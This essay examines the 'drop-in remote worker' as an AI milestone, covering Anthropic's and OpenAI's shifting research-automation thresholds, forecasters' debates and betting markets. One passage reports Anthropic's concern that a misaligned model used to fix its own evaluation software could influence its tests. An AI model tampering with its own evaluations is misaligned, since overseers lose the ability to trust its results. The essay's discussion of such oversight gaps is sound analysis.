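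In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his newsletter post about the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for deciding this had broken down. He reacted to the staff survey with "Yikes". He thought every other company's system was worse.

Anthropic repeated the survey in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. The model's system card reports the survey and then gives examples of where the model fell short of the company's research scientists and engineers. In the results quoted in a forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, 1 of 18 participants thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Another 4 thought Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of becoming one after three months' work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it clarified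 the question.

The surveys provide no good evidence that staff opinion changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, although Mythos Preview was plainly more capable. The figure of none for Opus 4.6 came after follow-up conversations, whereas the figure of one for Mythos Preview came before any. Before follow-up, 5 of 16 people (31%) gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and 5 of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview. The groups were also tiny, and the questions may not have been identical.

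Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's use of its examples of the model's failures. He argued that the company should ask whether its results ruled out the model being a drop-in junior researcher, and he thought they did not. (According to a reader's comment on *claude mythos the system card*, he accidentally wrote the opposite by including a stray "not".) His standard is closer than Anthropic's to the original promise, because it requires the company to prove that a model is safe. It is also very hard to meet, since human junior researchers make mistakes too, and a list of a model's mistakes will rarely prove that it couldn't do the job.

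In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded on May 28 that the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview, so the April assessment remained the more important one.

### From one junior to the entire staff

By the time of the Mythos survey, Anthropic had dropped the threshold that the survey resembled. It rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after reporting the 16 employees' opinions. The new version, 3.0, doesn't mention an entry-level researcher in its threshold for automated research. The working test became whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is essentially the old AI R&D-5 threshold.

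Readers found this threshold unclear because it could mean doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much smaller achievement if progress also depends on computers. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the speed of progress. In July it revised the threshold again and brought back a job-replacement test in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this time for a different type of employee.

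| Version | Date | What a model must do to cross the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Fully automate an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work, or dramatically accelerate progress |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | The same two standards, as separate levels with separate safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Compress two years of progress into one |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or cause progress to double in speed |

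A model now meets Anthropic's job test if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than about five times the cost. The 2024 threshold covered only the most junior researchers, so a model that could replace all of them but none of the senior ones would have crossed it but would not cross this one. The new test also sets a cost limit, which OpenAI's Charter did not.

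One exception to the acceleration test shows how hard such a rule is to write. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI systems doing research only kept progress at its old pace when a chip shortage would otherwise have slowed it sharply. The AI would be contributing a great deal, but Anthropic wants to detect progress that keeps getting faster. The company admitted in the same revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

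Anthropic also changed what follows from crossing the threshold. The earlier policy required safeguards that would make the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so misjudging one model does less damage than before. But Anthropic removed the 2024 rule's easiest condition to picture while it was struggling to show that its models didn't meet it.

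### OpenAI's assistant, intern and researcher

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, also measured AI self-improvement against research staff in its April 2025 version. A model would reach the "High" level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It would reach "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI would judge this by either of two signs: a superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may not last.

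OpenAI chose a more senior employee than Anthropic's junior researcher, but its test required less of the AI, which had to assist researchers rather than replace them. OpenAI also set 2024 as the baseline, so its researchers would still be compared with how they worked that year even if they came to depend on AI for half their work.

OpenAI has used job titles for its research goals as well. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern" as of September 6. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Aschenbrenner had expected models to do that job by the end of 2027.

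The title "intern" suggests more independence than OpenAI has measured. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Such help fits the definition, since an intern works under direction, but the tasks were much shorter than the few days it specifies. Who chose the tasks also matters, because an intern given only well-defined work depends on a colleague to define it, and defining the work can be the hardest part of research.

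Anthropic published a different kind of figure later that month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Like Nilsson's fraction of jobs, this figure measures partial progress without requiring a judgment about whether AI could replace any one employee. The rise is large, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share could also have risen because staff now start many small experiments that suit Claude and that nobody would have bothered with before, in which case Claude could lead a quarter of the work without having taken over a quarter of what any employee used to do.

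### What a job title adds to a safety rule

The main advantage of using a junior researcher as the benchmark is that the people applying the rule have worked with junior researchers. Anthropic could put the question to 16 employees because they knew how their junior colleagues perform, even in a bad week. Those employees could not directly observe two years of progress being compressed into one. Anthropic had to revise the definition based on that compression twice in less than five months, whereas the wording about the junior researcher hardly changed from 2024 until Anthropic dropped it. A job also includes requirements that tests tend to leave out, such as remembering what went wrong two months earlier.

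The disadvantage is that only Anthropic knows exactly what its junior researchers do, so it has to judge its own models. For Opus 4.6, three internal teams assessed the model, a fourth criticised their report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. The internal critics are a safeguard, but they also work for Anthropic. METR's review was a stronger safeguard, although Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR reported that Anthropic removed nothing, but it wants Anthropic to have no veto over future reviews.

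Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic must arrange an outside review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly decided that a model had not, the policy would not require the review that might catch the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees some of Anthropic's decisions, can ask for a review in other cases, which reduces the problem.

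METR also objected to the word "fully". AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction of the research. No researcher's job would then be fully automated, but progress could be much faster. Aschenbrenner's slower scenario included a stage like this. Anthropic's separate acceleration test is meant to catch such a case, but only once progress has sped up or Anthropic expects it to. A test of the job might give warning earlier.

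Finally, the job changes while the company is testing whether a model can do it. Anthropic reported that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested Opus 4.6, to analyse the results and to fix problems under time pressure. It raised this as a safety concern because a misaligned model could influence its own tests. This use also changes the job to which the model is compared, since some of the work would once have gone to a junior researcher, who may now spend the time checking what Claude has done. If checking Claude becomes most of the job, a model cannot fully automate it without supervising itself, and the threshold becomes harder to reach as the model improves. OpenAI's 2024 baseline avoids this problem, but it relies on people remembering how they worked before the assistants arrived, which researchers hired since then cannot do.

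## How have forecasters turned the idea into questions that can be settled?

At a conference in New York, a moderator asked ten panellists whether AGI, which he defined as AI that can do everything humans can do, would probably arrive by 2030. Seven or eight raised their hands. When he then asked about jobs, eight expected AI to create more than it destroyed over the next ten years. Ajeya Cotra, a panellist who raised her hand for neither, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that when she pressed some of the others on the apparent contradiction, they backed away from the definition and asked what AGI really meant.

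Forecasters who want to compare dates, or bet on them, have to agree beforehand on the wording of a question and its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Several have tried this with the drop-in remote worker, but their probability estimates still range from about 6% to more than 60% for dates less than a year apart.

### Ninety-nine per cent of remote jobs

In November 2023 Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI) spent three hours debating in writing when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had invited them to the discussion, published as *AI Timelines* (2023). Each gave a median, the date by which they thought AI would be as likely as not to have this ability.

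Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Counted from November 2023, those medians fall in late 2027, late 2036 and late 2063. In their conversation, the three used the slightly rounder dates of 2027, 2037 and 2065.

Habryka wanted a question that all three would understand the same way, and he took the wording from slides Cotra had shared. "Fully remote" excludes robotics. "Current" fixes the list of jobs, so that new kinds of work can't keep pushing the date back, and 99% allows for a few jobs that prove hard to automate. The most important words are "able to", because they make the question about when work could be automated, rather than when it is.

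Seven months before Aschenbrenner published his essay, Cotra estimated the probability of "drop-in replacements" for 99% of remote jobs, whether or not firms had rolled them out.

### Why the dates were 36 years apart

Cotra and Kokotajlo both estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when somebody could afford it. In 2023 companies could still train far larger models by spending more on chips that already existed. Cotra expected this to last three or four years, until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, progress would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. She put the chance of reaching the 99% milestone before spending reached that level at about 25%, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

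Kokotajlo argued partly from his own job at OpenAI. He believed his team could go something like ten times faster with an AI equivalent of a remote engineer, and he didn't think GPT-4 was very far from being one. Cotra replied that engineers are only part of what research needs, and that models were still poor at learning new things from a few examples. She expected the first AI able to do an OpenAI engineer's work to resemble a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon. Its makers would have trained it so thoroughly for coding that it hardly needed to learn on the job. Such a system might transform AI research and still do poorly as a clerk at a furniture wholesaler, where most of what matters is specific to the firm.

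Erdil's objection was more general. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would think models based on computing power had captured most of what mattered. He said that if he fully accepted those models, he would roughly agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If they were wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a long wait.

That is enough to explain most of the gap between his forecast and Cotra's. If half of his belief follows her forecast, that half gives only a 25% chance by 2036. For his median to be 2036, he needs another 25 points, which have to come largely from scenarios in which nobody yet knows how to build such a system. He gave a one-in-three chance that the milestone was more than 75 years away.

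They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law, a programmers' joke, holds that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo allowed for this by adding about three years. Erdil thought a forecaster should multiply the wait instead, as for any other project. Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate projects when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to adjust a well-established trend. He had arrived at 2027 by doubling the wait in his own shortest scenario, in which AGI came in 2025. The disagreement depends on whether AI learning to do office work is more like a trend, such as the falling price of solar panels, or a project, such as building a railway, and neither side had a way to show which.

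Near the end, Kokotajlo outlined a rapid path to superintelligence and asked what each of them would think of "AGI by 2027" if the stages of that path happened.

| If this happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can read a screen and click | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular agent that people leave running | 65% | 37% | 12% |
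| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat the agent as a co-worker and give it their passwords | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: the AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil surprised Cotra by raising his estimate from 30% to 95%. He had read "doing all the work" as running the whole laboratory. If the AI did only the technical research, he said, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. The two readings of the phrase therefore led to estimates up to 65 percentage points apart, even though the participants knew the subject and had tried to be clear.

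### How the three have changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, was among those who reviewed the dialogue in early 2025. He thought that the arguments had held up but that progress had been faster than Erdil expected. Erdil had suggested that AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years and that a single AI company might earn $30 billion a year in ten years. Models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, as Cotra notes in her forecasts for 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026).

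During the early-2025 review, Erdil cut his median for automating remote jobs from 40 years to 30, singling out the growth of AI companies' revenue. A few months later he cut it to about 20. He explained that figure in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which Sharmake reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay makes the most careful case for a long wait, based on financial evidence.

Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and Dingel and Neiman found that jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of wages, so those jobs pay around $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplied this by four to include the rest of the world, which gives about $30 trillion, then cut it to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He then asked when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would have that much annual revenue. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage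 rate, it would take seven or eight years.

But since early 2023 Nvidia's annual revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, rather than by a constant percentage. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought this was much too pessimistic and chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He compared this slowdown with that of internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, doubled at most twice more over the next 25 years.

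A second calculation gave a similar date. It assumed that AI needs at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces, or 10^15 operations a second per brain, the starting figure in Cotra's 2020 report. If chips keep getting cheaper at the recent rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 operations a second in twenty years, roughly ten times the total for all human brains. He gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

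The revenue threshold has two problems. A reader of the repost objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies put into AI, not what AI produces. Also, if competition pushes prices down as McGrew expects, AI could do all $20 trillion worth of work but bring in only a fraction of that, so the milestone could pass long before the revenue arrived. Erdil's answer is that AI able to do long, messy jobs will be expensive to run at first. His threshold also differs from his 2023 forecast, which was about when AI could do the jobs, because revenue on that scale would arrive only after customers had given it the work.

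Cotra also moved her forecast earlier. In early 2025 she wrote that AI had improved at programming tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Her timelines had become similar to Greenblatt's, which he placed midway between her old view and Kokotajlo's. On his scale, that is about seven years after the dialogue, or around 2031. But she had also expected to have an agent by early 2025 that could book flights and restaurants for her, and she didn't have one. She said she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if both advances had come earlier than she expected.

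She told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to be better than any human expert at every task done remotely from a computer, "probably in the early 2030s". This is only about five years earlier than her 2036 date for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, but her view has changed by more than that because the new standard is much higher. Replacing those jobs requires AI to match ordinary workers, not the best virologist alive.

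On January 14, 2026, she put a 5% chance on that expert-beating AI by the end of December, and 10% on AI that could run AI research almost alone. She would count the second milestone as met if dismissing the leading AI company's entire technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. Within weeks, newer models had made her software forecasts look "much too conservative", she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had guessed that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at programming tasks that take a person 24 hours, and now guessed over 100 hours. She kept her 10% forecast for AI research because she thought that research also takes judgement and creativity, in which people were still ahead.

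Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in early 2025, but it has since moved later, then partway back. The AI Futures Project, which he now leads, forecasts a slightly different event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder" that could take over an AI company's programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for that event from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Programming is a small part of remote work, so Kokotajlo's date for 99% of remote jobs is presumably later than mid-2028, and his 2023 estimate of four years now seems too short by his own reckoning.

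His reasons for the latest change were mostly about coding. The trend in METR's measurements was steeper than he had thought, and the AI Futures Project reports that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder. He now assumes it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, down from three.

Other forecasters have moved their dates back and forth in the same way. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, compared the published medians of more than a dozen people and groups in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). It found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and that several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The comparison is rough because FutureSearch had to treat somewhat different definitions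 as one. Wiblin, summing up the evidence in July 2026, moved his own timelines about a year earlier. He still thought the mid-2030s were possible, partly because nobody had measured whether AI was improving as quickly at messy work as at neatly specified work.

In 2026 Kokotajlo and Erdil also returned to the table of stages. Kokotajlo thought the world had reached roughly the "co-worker" stage, a few months late. By the numbers they gave in 2023, Erdil should then have put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 30%. He did not, and he could no longer remember what he had taken that stage to mean. He conceded that he had been too pessimistic about the pace of progress, but claimed success for his other prediction, that the stages were too vague for anyone to say whether they had happened.

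### "The Cheap Remote Worker"

Kokotajlo's best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which he published with Lifland and three other co-authors in April 2025. In the July 2027 entry, titled "The Cheap Remote Worker", OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. This model is better than the typical OpenBrain employee and ten times cheaper to run than Agent-3, which the company has been using internally. Chris Spoke, a newsletter writer, treats this worker and Aschenbrenner's as the same idea. Every few months he uses ChatGPT to check both forecasts against events.

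In the scenario, companies almost stop hiring programmers, but consultants who help businesses integrate AI do better than ever, whereas Aschenbrenner's worker was supposed to make most of that consulting unnecessary. The remote worker on sale is a cut-down version of a system the laboratory has already put to work on its own research. By the time the wholesaler's owner can hire it, the consequences that most concern the authors are well under way.

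Readers who have tried to score the scenario have had to rewrite parts of it. One of its predictions for late 2026 is that AI can do everything taught in a computer science degree. A trader on the betting site Manifold asked why that was not already true. The person running the market replied that he would count it as true once there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer, which is a much harder test than the original prediction.

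### Betting on Aschenbrenner's worker

Manifold is a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write. The price of a "yes" serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Zvi Mowshowitz used it to ask about the essay directly, in Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*

Under Mowshowitz's rules, the answer is yes if, by December 24, 2027, the public knows that a company or anyone else has created something that "roughly equates to" the worker in the essay, or is at least as capable. The system need not be on sale, and it counts even if its makers use it only internally. Mowshowitz will accept Aschenbrenner's verdict if Aschenbrenner declares that it has or hasn't happened, and will otherwise use his own judgement.

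The price on Manifold rose from 54% on September 20, 2024, to 63% by November 30, and was 61% on December 16, when 187 people had traded. These prices all date from the year the essay appeared, so they reflect how the forecast struck people who had recently read it, not how it has fared since. The rise over the autumn is small enough that a few enthusiasts could have caused it. One buyer said AI's latest results in mathematics had convinced him.

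The traders soon found gaps in the wording. One wondered whether the question was about a general office worker or only a software engineer, which he thought much easier to build. Another pointed out that Aschenbrenner's chapter also predicts AI able to do basically all remote jobs, and asked whether that was the same claim or a stronger one. A third listed what he would need to see, including learning on the job and a grasp of three-dimensional space, and in the process stopped expecting such a worker by 2027. He reasoned that firms would have to write down each role in detail and keep correcting the file, so the worker would hardly be drop-in.

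In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja nonetheless included the question in a list of dated predictions, with the same allowance for systems used only internally.

### Asking for more, or for something easier to count

A much smaller market on Manifold, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, is based on a literal reading of the essay's sweeping version of the idea. It resolves yes only if AI has fully automated every remote job that does not legally require a person by January 1, 2027. The systems must be on sale and in wide use, and no human may still be needed for any part of the work. According to Manifold, the price was 6% in both May and July 2025.

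Even 6% is probably too high, since a single firm that kept one human copy-editor out of habit would arguably make the answer no. But only 19 people had traded, and they had little reason to correct the price: someone certain of a no would have tied up 94 units of play money for a year and a half to win 6. A price near zero on such a site means little more than "very unlikely".

Other questions are settled by a published measurement. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and reports an automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the human standard. In Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, traders bet on the highest official rate by the end of 2026. In February 2026 they thought 20–30% was the most likely range, with even odds of a result above or below 30%. They gave a 4% chance of 80% or more.

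A companion question, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, had attracted seven traders by March 2026. They put 65% on 2027, 19% on 2028 and 9% on 2026, the last more than twice the figure in the other market. They also put 2% on 2025, a year that had already ended. Nobody had corrected this, though it would have been easy to do, which is a reason to give the 65% little weight.

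Metaculus, a forecasting site older than the term "drop-in remote worker", defines AGI by tests rather than jobs. Its main question about AGI is when a single system will pass all of them. The system must hold a two-hour conversation without being recognized as a machine, score highly on exam questions from many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. In July 2026 the forecasters' median was October 2032 for this question and August 2028 for a weaker one that doesn't involve a robot.

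Anyone can check such tests without asking an employer. But passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing a remote worker's job. A system could be an excellent accountant and fail the model car test because it has no hands, while another could pass all four tests and be unable to remember what a supplier promised a few days earlier.

| Question | What has to happen | Does AI count if firms haven't adopted it? | Who decides | Forecast |
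|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of current remote jobs (2023 dialogue) | AI is able to replace them | Yes | Nobody; the forecasters compared opinions | Medians of 2027, 2036 and 2063 |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker by December 24, 2027 | Something roughly equal to it exists | Yes, even if unreleased, but the public must know of it | Aschenbrenner, or Mowshowitz if he is silent | 61% (December 2024) |
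| All remote jobs by January 1, 2027 | AI has fully automated every one that needs no legal person | No | The market's creator | 6% (July 2025) |
| Best Remote Labor Index score by the end of 2026 | The organisers report a rate | Yes, if it works within realistic limits | The organisers, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety | About 30% of projects (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index at 80% | The official rate first reaches 80% | Yes | The official leaderboard | 65% for 2027 (March 2026) |
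| AI research almost without people by the end of 2026 | The leading company could lose its technical staff and under 25% of its pace | Yes | Cotra | 10% (early 2026) |
| Metaculus's first general AI system | One system passes four tests | Yes, once its makers announce it | Metaculus | October 2032 (July 2026) |

### Why the odds are so far apart

The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answered at different times. Much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded, because the same person can give very different answers to different wordings without changing their beliefs.

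In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra argues that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She separates three points in the automation of a field. At adequacy, machines could make some progress, however slowly, if all the people left. At parity, losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people. At supremacy, people only hinder the work. For AI research, she puts adequacy within a couple of years of 2026, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Her forecast for when AI will automate AI research therefore ranges from about 2028 to about 2031, depending on which point is meant.

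The share of jobs a question covers also matters. A question about all remote jobs can't resolve yes until AI can do the hardest one, while a question about a drop-in worker may need only an agent that does several ordinary jobs well. Amodei's "powerful AI" is more demanding still, since it has to outperform Nobel Prize winners. A post on Redwood Research's blog gave a precise version of it about a 6% chance by early 2027. Because the standard is higher, someone could consistently accept both that estimate and the 61% for Aschenbrenner's worker.

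People also confuse what AI can do with what employers have done with it. A comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter, includes a forecast of a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader replied that in that case employment in those fields should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered a bet at three to one. The odds matched the 25% forecast, but the bet was on employment rather than on what AI could do. An AI able to do a wholesaler's accounts could be finished in November 2027 without any clerk losing a job by the end of the year.

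One remedy is to leave adoption out of the question, as Habryka did. But an ability that no one uses can't be observed, so the answer depends on someone's opinion of what the AI would do if it were given the job. Cotra, who now avoids the term AGI, has come to prefer targets that depend partly on use. Hers is a population of AI systems that could keep itself running and growing if every human died, which would require robots, mines and chip factories already in place. She sees the dependence on use as an advantage, because someone who expects companies to automate slowly holds an important view about the future, and their answer to the question should reflect it.

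Counting internal use should raise the odds of a yes, since AI companies can use a system long before they sell it. It also makes those companies the main source of evidence. Under Mowshowitz's rules, a laboratory's quiet replacement of its engineers would not count until it became public, and he would have to decide whether to believe a laboratory that claimed to have done it.

Forecasts can also depend on who judges the outcome. One trader noted that Aschenbrenner has a modest incentive to confirm his own predictions, and asked how much people's forecasts would change if Mowshowitz ruled alone. A believer in the 2027 date said he would drop from about 60% to perhaps 50%. He was thus giving about a 10% chance that Aschenbrenner would say a system met his prediction when Mowshowitz, a sympathetic outsider, would not.

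## Is the milestone as concrete as it looks?

The main attraction of the drop-in remote worker as a milestone is that everyone would recognise it, yet traders who bet on it keep having to ask one another what it is. People who like the description make at least five separate claims for it, some much better than others: anyone can picture a colleague, nobody has to decide whether a machine is conscious, robots can come later, wages put a price on the milestone, and employers' choices can show whether it has been reached.

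### What the description gets right

The claim about consciousness is the soundest. Philosophers could keep arguing about whether a program understands an invoice, and the owner of the furniture wholesaler would still know whether the supplier had been paid. Turing wanted his test to avoid the same argument, but people who try to use it run into others. The creator of Manifold's market *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, who was still revising its rules in April 2025, considered a long version of the test with expert judges. One reader pointed out that an honest AI would fail because it would admit to being a machine. The creator suggested that the human contestants could pretend to be machines too. Another reader thought that an AI capable of ruling the world might still fail, since judges who probe hard enough will always find something odd. The creator then agreed to treat the test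 as neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, and to rely more on the drop-in remote worker.

Leaving out robots works nearly as well, because it removes a whole field of engineering from the forecast, but the question that remains isn't purely about software. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of a medical researcher. Whether an AI can outperform one depends partly on whether people let AI systems run large experiments on patients. Kapoor and Narayanan think people should refuse, in which case no AI could do the job, however capable it was.

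Anyone can picture a colleague, but people picture different ones. The wholesaler's owner might imagine an experienced clerk, and a programmer might imagine a promising junior. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that people disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 was AGI because they were thinking of different kinds of work. Picturing a colleague also brings in the assumption that abilities go together, as they tend to in humans. A person who can solve doctoral-level mathematics problems can usually tell an easy question from a hard one. GPT-5 had to decide which questions deserved long thought, and Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) notes reports that it often decided wrongly. Someone who hears that an AI has a doctorate's worth of knowledge and then hears it called a colleague will probably assume that it has ordinary good sense as well.

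Wages give the milestone a price, but that price changes when wages do. If AI halved the pay of support staff, an agent that had cost a tenth of a wage would cost a fifth of one without having changed. Kapoor and Narayanan expect something like this in general, with a task losing value as it becomes cheap to automate and people moving to tasks that AI can't yet do.

The test by employers' choices is the weakest of the five. The creator of a Manifold market proposed that AGI has arrived when anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI, but he excluded preferences for humans based on law, ethics or public relations. He was right to, since a bank that keeps human advisers because a regulator requires them is not evidence of what the AI can do. But with the exclusion, somebody has to guess what employers would do without regulators or a reputation to protect, so the test no longer rests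 on their actual choices.

Kapoor and Narayanan call it a "category error" to test an AI in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer depends on how firms choose to use it. That claim seems too strong. Testers can give an AI real freelance projects, as the Remote Labor Index does, and learn something about its ability before any firm uses it. They learn much less about how well it would do jobs that consist of knowing a particular firm.

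### One support agent, four verdicts

Suppose the company that makes the wholesaler's accounting software employs five people to answer customers' questions. They handle 1,000 cases a week at 12 minutes each, which is 200 hours of work. At $25 an hour, that costs $5,000 a week.

The company then builds an agent for its own use that can handle 90% of the cases at a tenth of the wage, which comes to $450 for 900 cases. People still handle the other 100, which takes 20 hours. One in ten of the agent's answers also needs a six-minute check by a person before it goes out. The cost depends heavily on whether anyone knows in advance which answers those are.

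| | Staff hours a week | Weekly cost | Share of the old cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 200 | $5,000 | 100% |
| The agent flags the 90 doubtful answers | 29 | $1,175 | 24% |
| Nobody can tell which 90 are doubtful, so staff check all 900 | 110 | $3,200 | 64% |

The company needs one person for less than a full week in the better case and nearly three in the worse case. Both cases fit the description of an agent that does 90% of the job at a tenth of the wage.

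Four published criteria give different verdicts on the better case.

| Criterion | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No |
| Mowshowitz's rules for Aschenbrenner's worker | Something roughly equal to it exists, even if only one company uses it | Doubtful |
| The hiring test on Manifold | Employers would prefer an AI for remote work, judged by the work alone | Yes for this job, no for remote jobs in general |
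| A trader's checklist on the same market | 90% success with no more supervision than a person needs, in three kinds of work | Depends on the counting, then fails on breadth |

The trader got the checklist from Claude 3.7, one of Anthropic's models, and found it useful. The checklist's 90% threshold looks like the most precise number in the table, but it could apply either to the tasks the company assigns to the agent or to the whole job. The agent completes 810 cases without help, which is 90% of the 900 it takes on but only 81% of the 1,000 in the job, so it passes only under the first interpretation.

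### Where the verdicts come from

Much of the disagreement is about which jobs count. The company's agent can do one job, so it doesn't meet the Charter's standard of "most". The creator of the Manifold market expected AI to beat the cheapest and least skilled remote workers first, and considered setting the threshold at the median college-educated native speaker in a rich country. That threshold would exclude an agent that was better than most people who do support work. Aschenbrenner's essay doesn't settle the matter because it uses three different standards.

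Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them, which was a problem for Anthropic's junior-researcher test too. Once an agent takes over part of customer support, the remaining employee spends the week on furious customers and doubtful answers. If that work is now "the support job", the agent does none of it. Asking only about "current" jobs, as the forecasters did in 2023, avoids this problem. But some of those jobs will no longer exist in their old form by the time anyone checks the forecast, so a judge would have to imagine them.

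The word "full" causes a related problem. Asking when AI will fully automate support means, in practice, asking when the company will part with its last support employee. It may keep her for years, because she costs little compared with the other four and somebody has to be responsible when a customer sues. Driverless taxi companies still employ people who can help a car remotely. Cheap support may even create work. If the company answered nearly seven times as many questions, perhaps by helping people who don't pay for the software, checking and difficult cases would again fill 200 hours a week, and all five employees would keep their jobs. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient engines would make Britain burn more coal.

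Supervision is hard to judge because human workers have supervisors too. Call centre managers commonly listen to a sample of calls, so checking one in ten of the agent's answers may be no more supervision than a new recruit would get. Yet the agent would be far from Aschenbrenner's worker, whom an employer could leave alone for weeks. Handling a million 12-minute support cases wouldn't show that it could complete a month-long project.

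The Manifold rules treat cost more sensibly than most definitions do. An AI that is slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count, but one that is slower and much cheaper might, if hiring it would commonly make sense. The support agent passes easily in the better case and less easily in the worse one, so its ability to detect its own doubtful answers matters as much as its price.

That ability matters for reliability too. A success rate counts all errors equally, though wrongly telling a customer to restart the program does less harm than telling her to delete last year's accounts. An employer might reasonably prefer a person who makes more mistakes but no serious ones.

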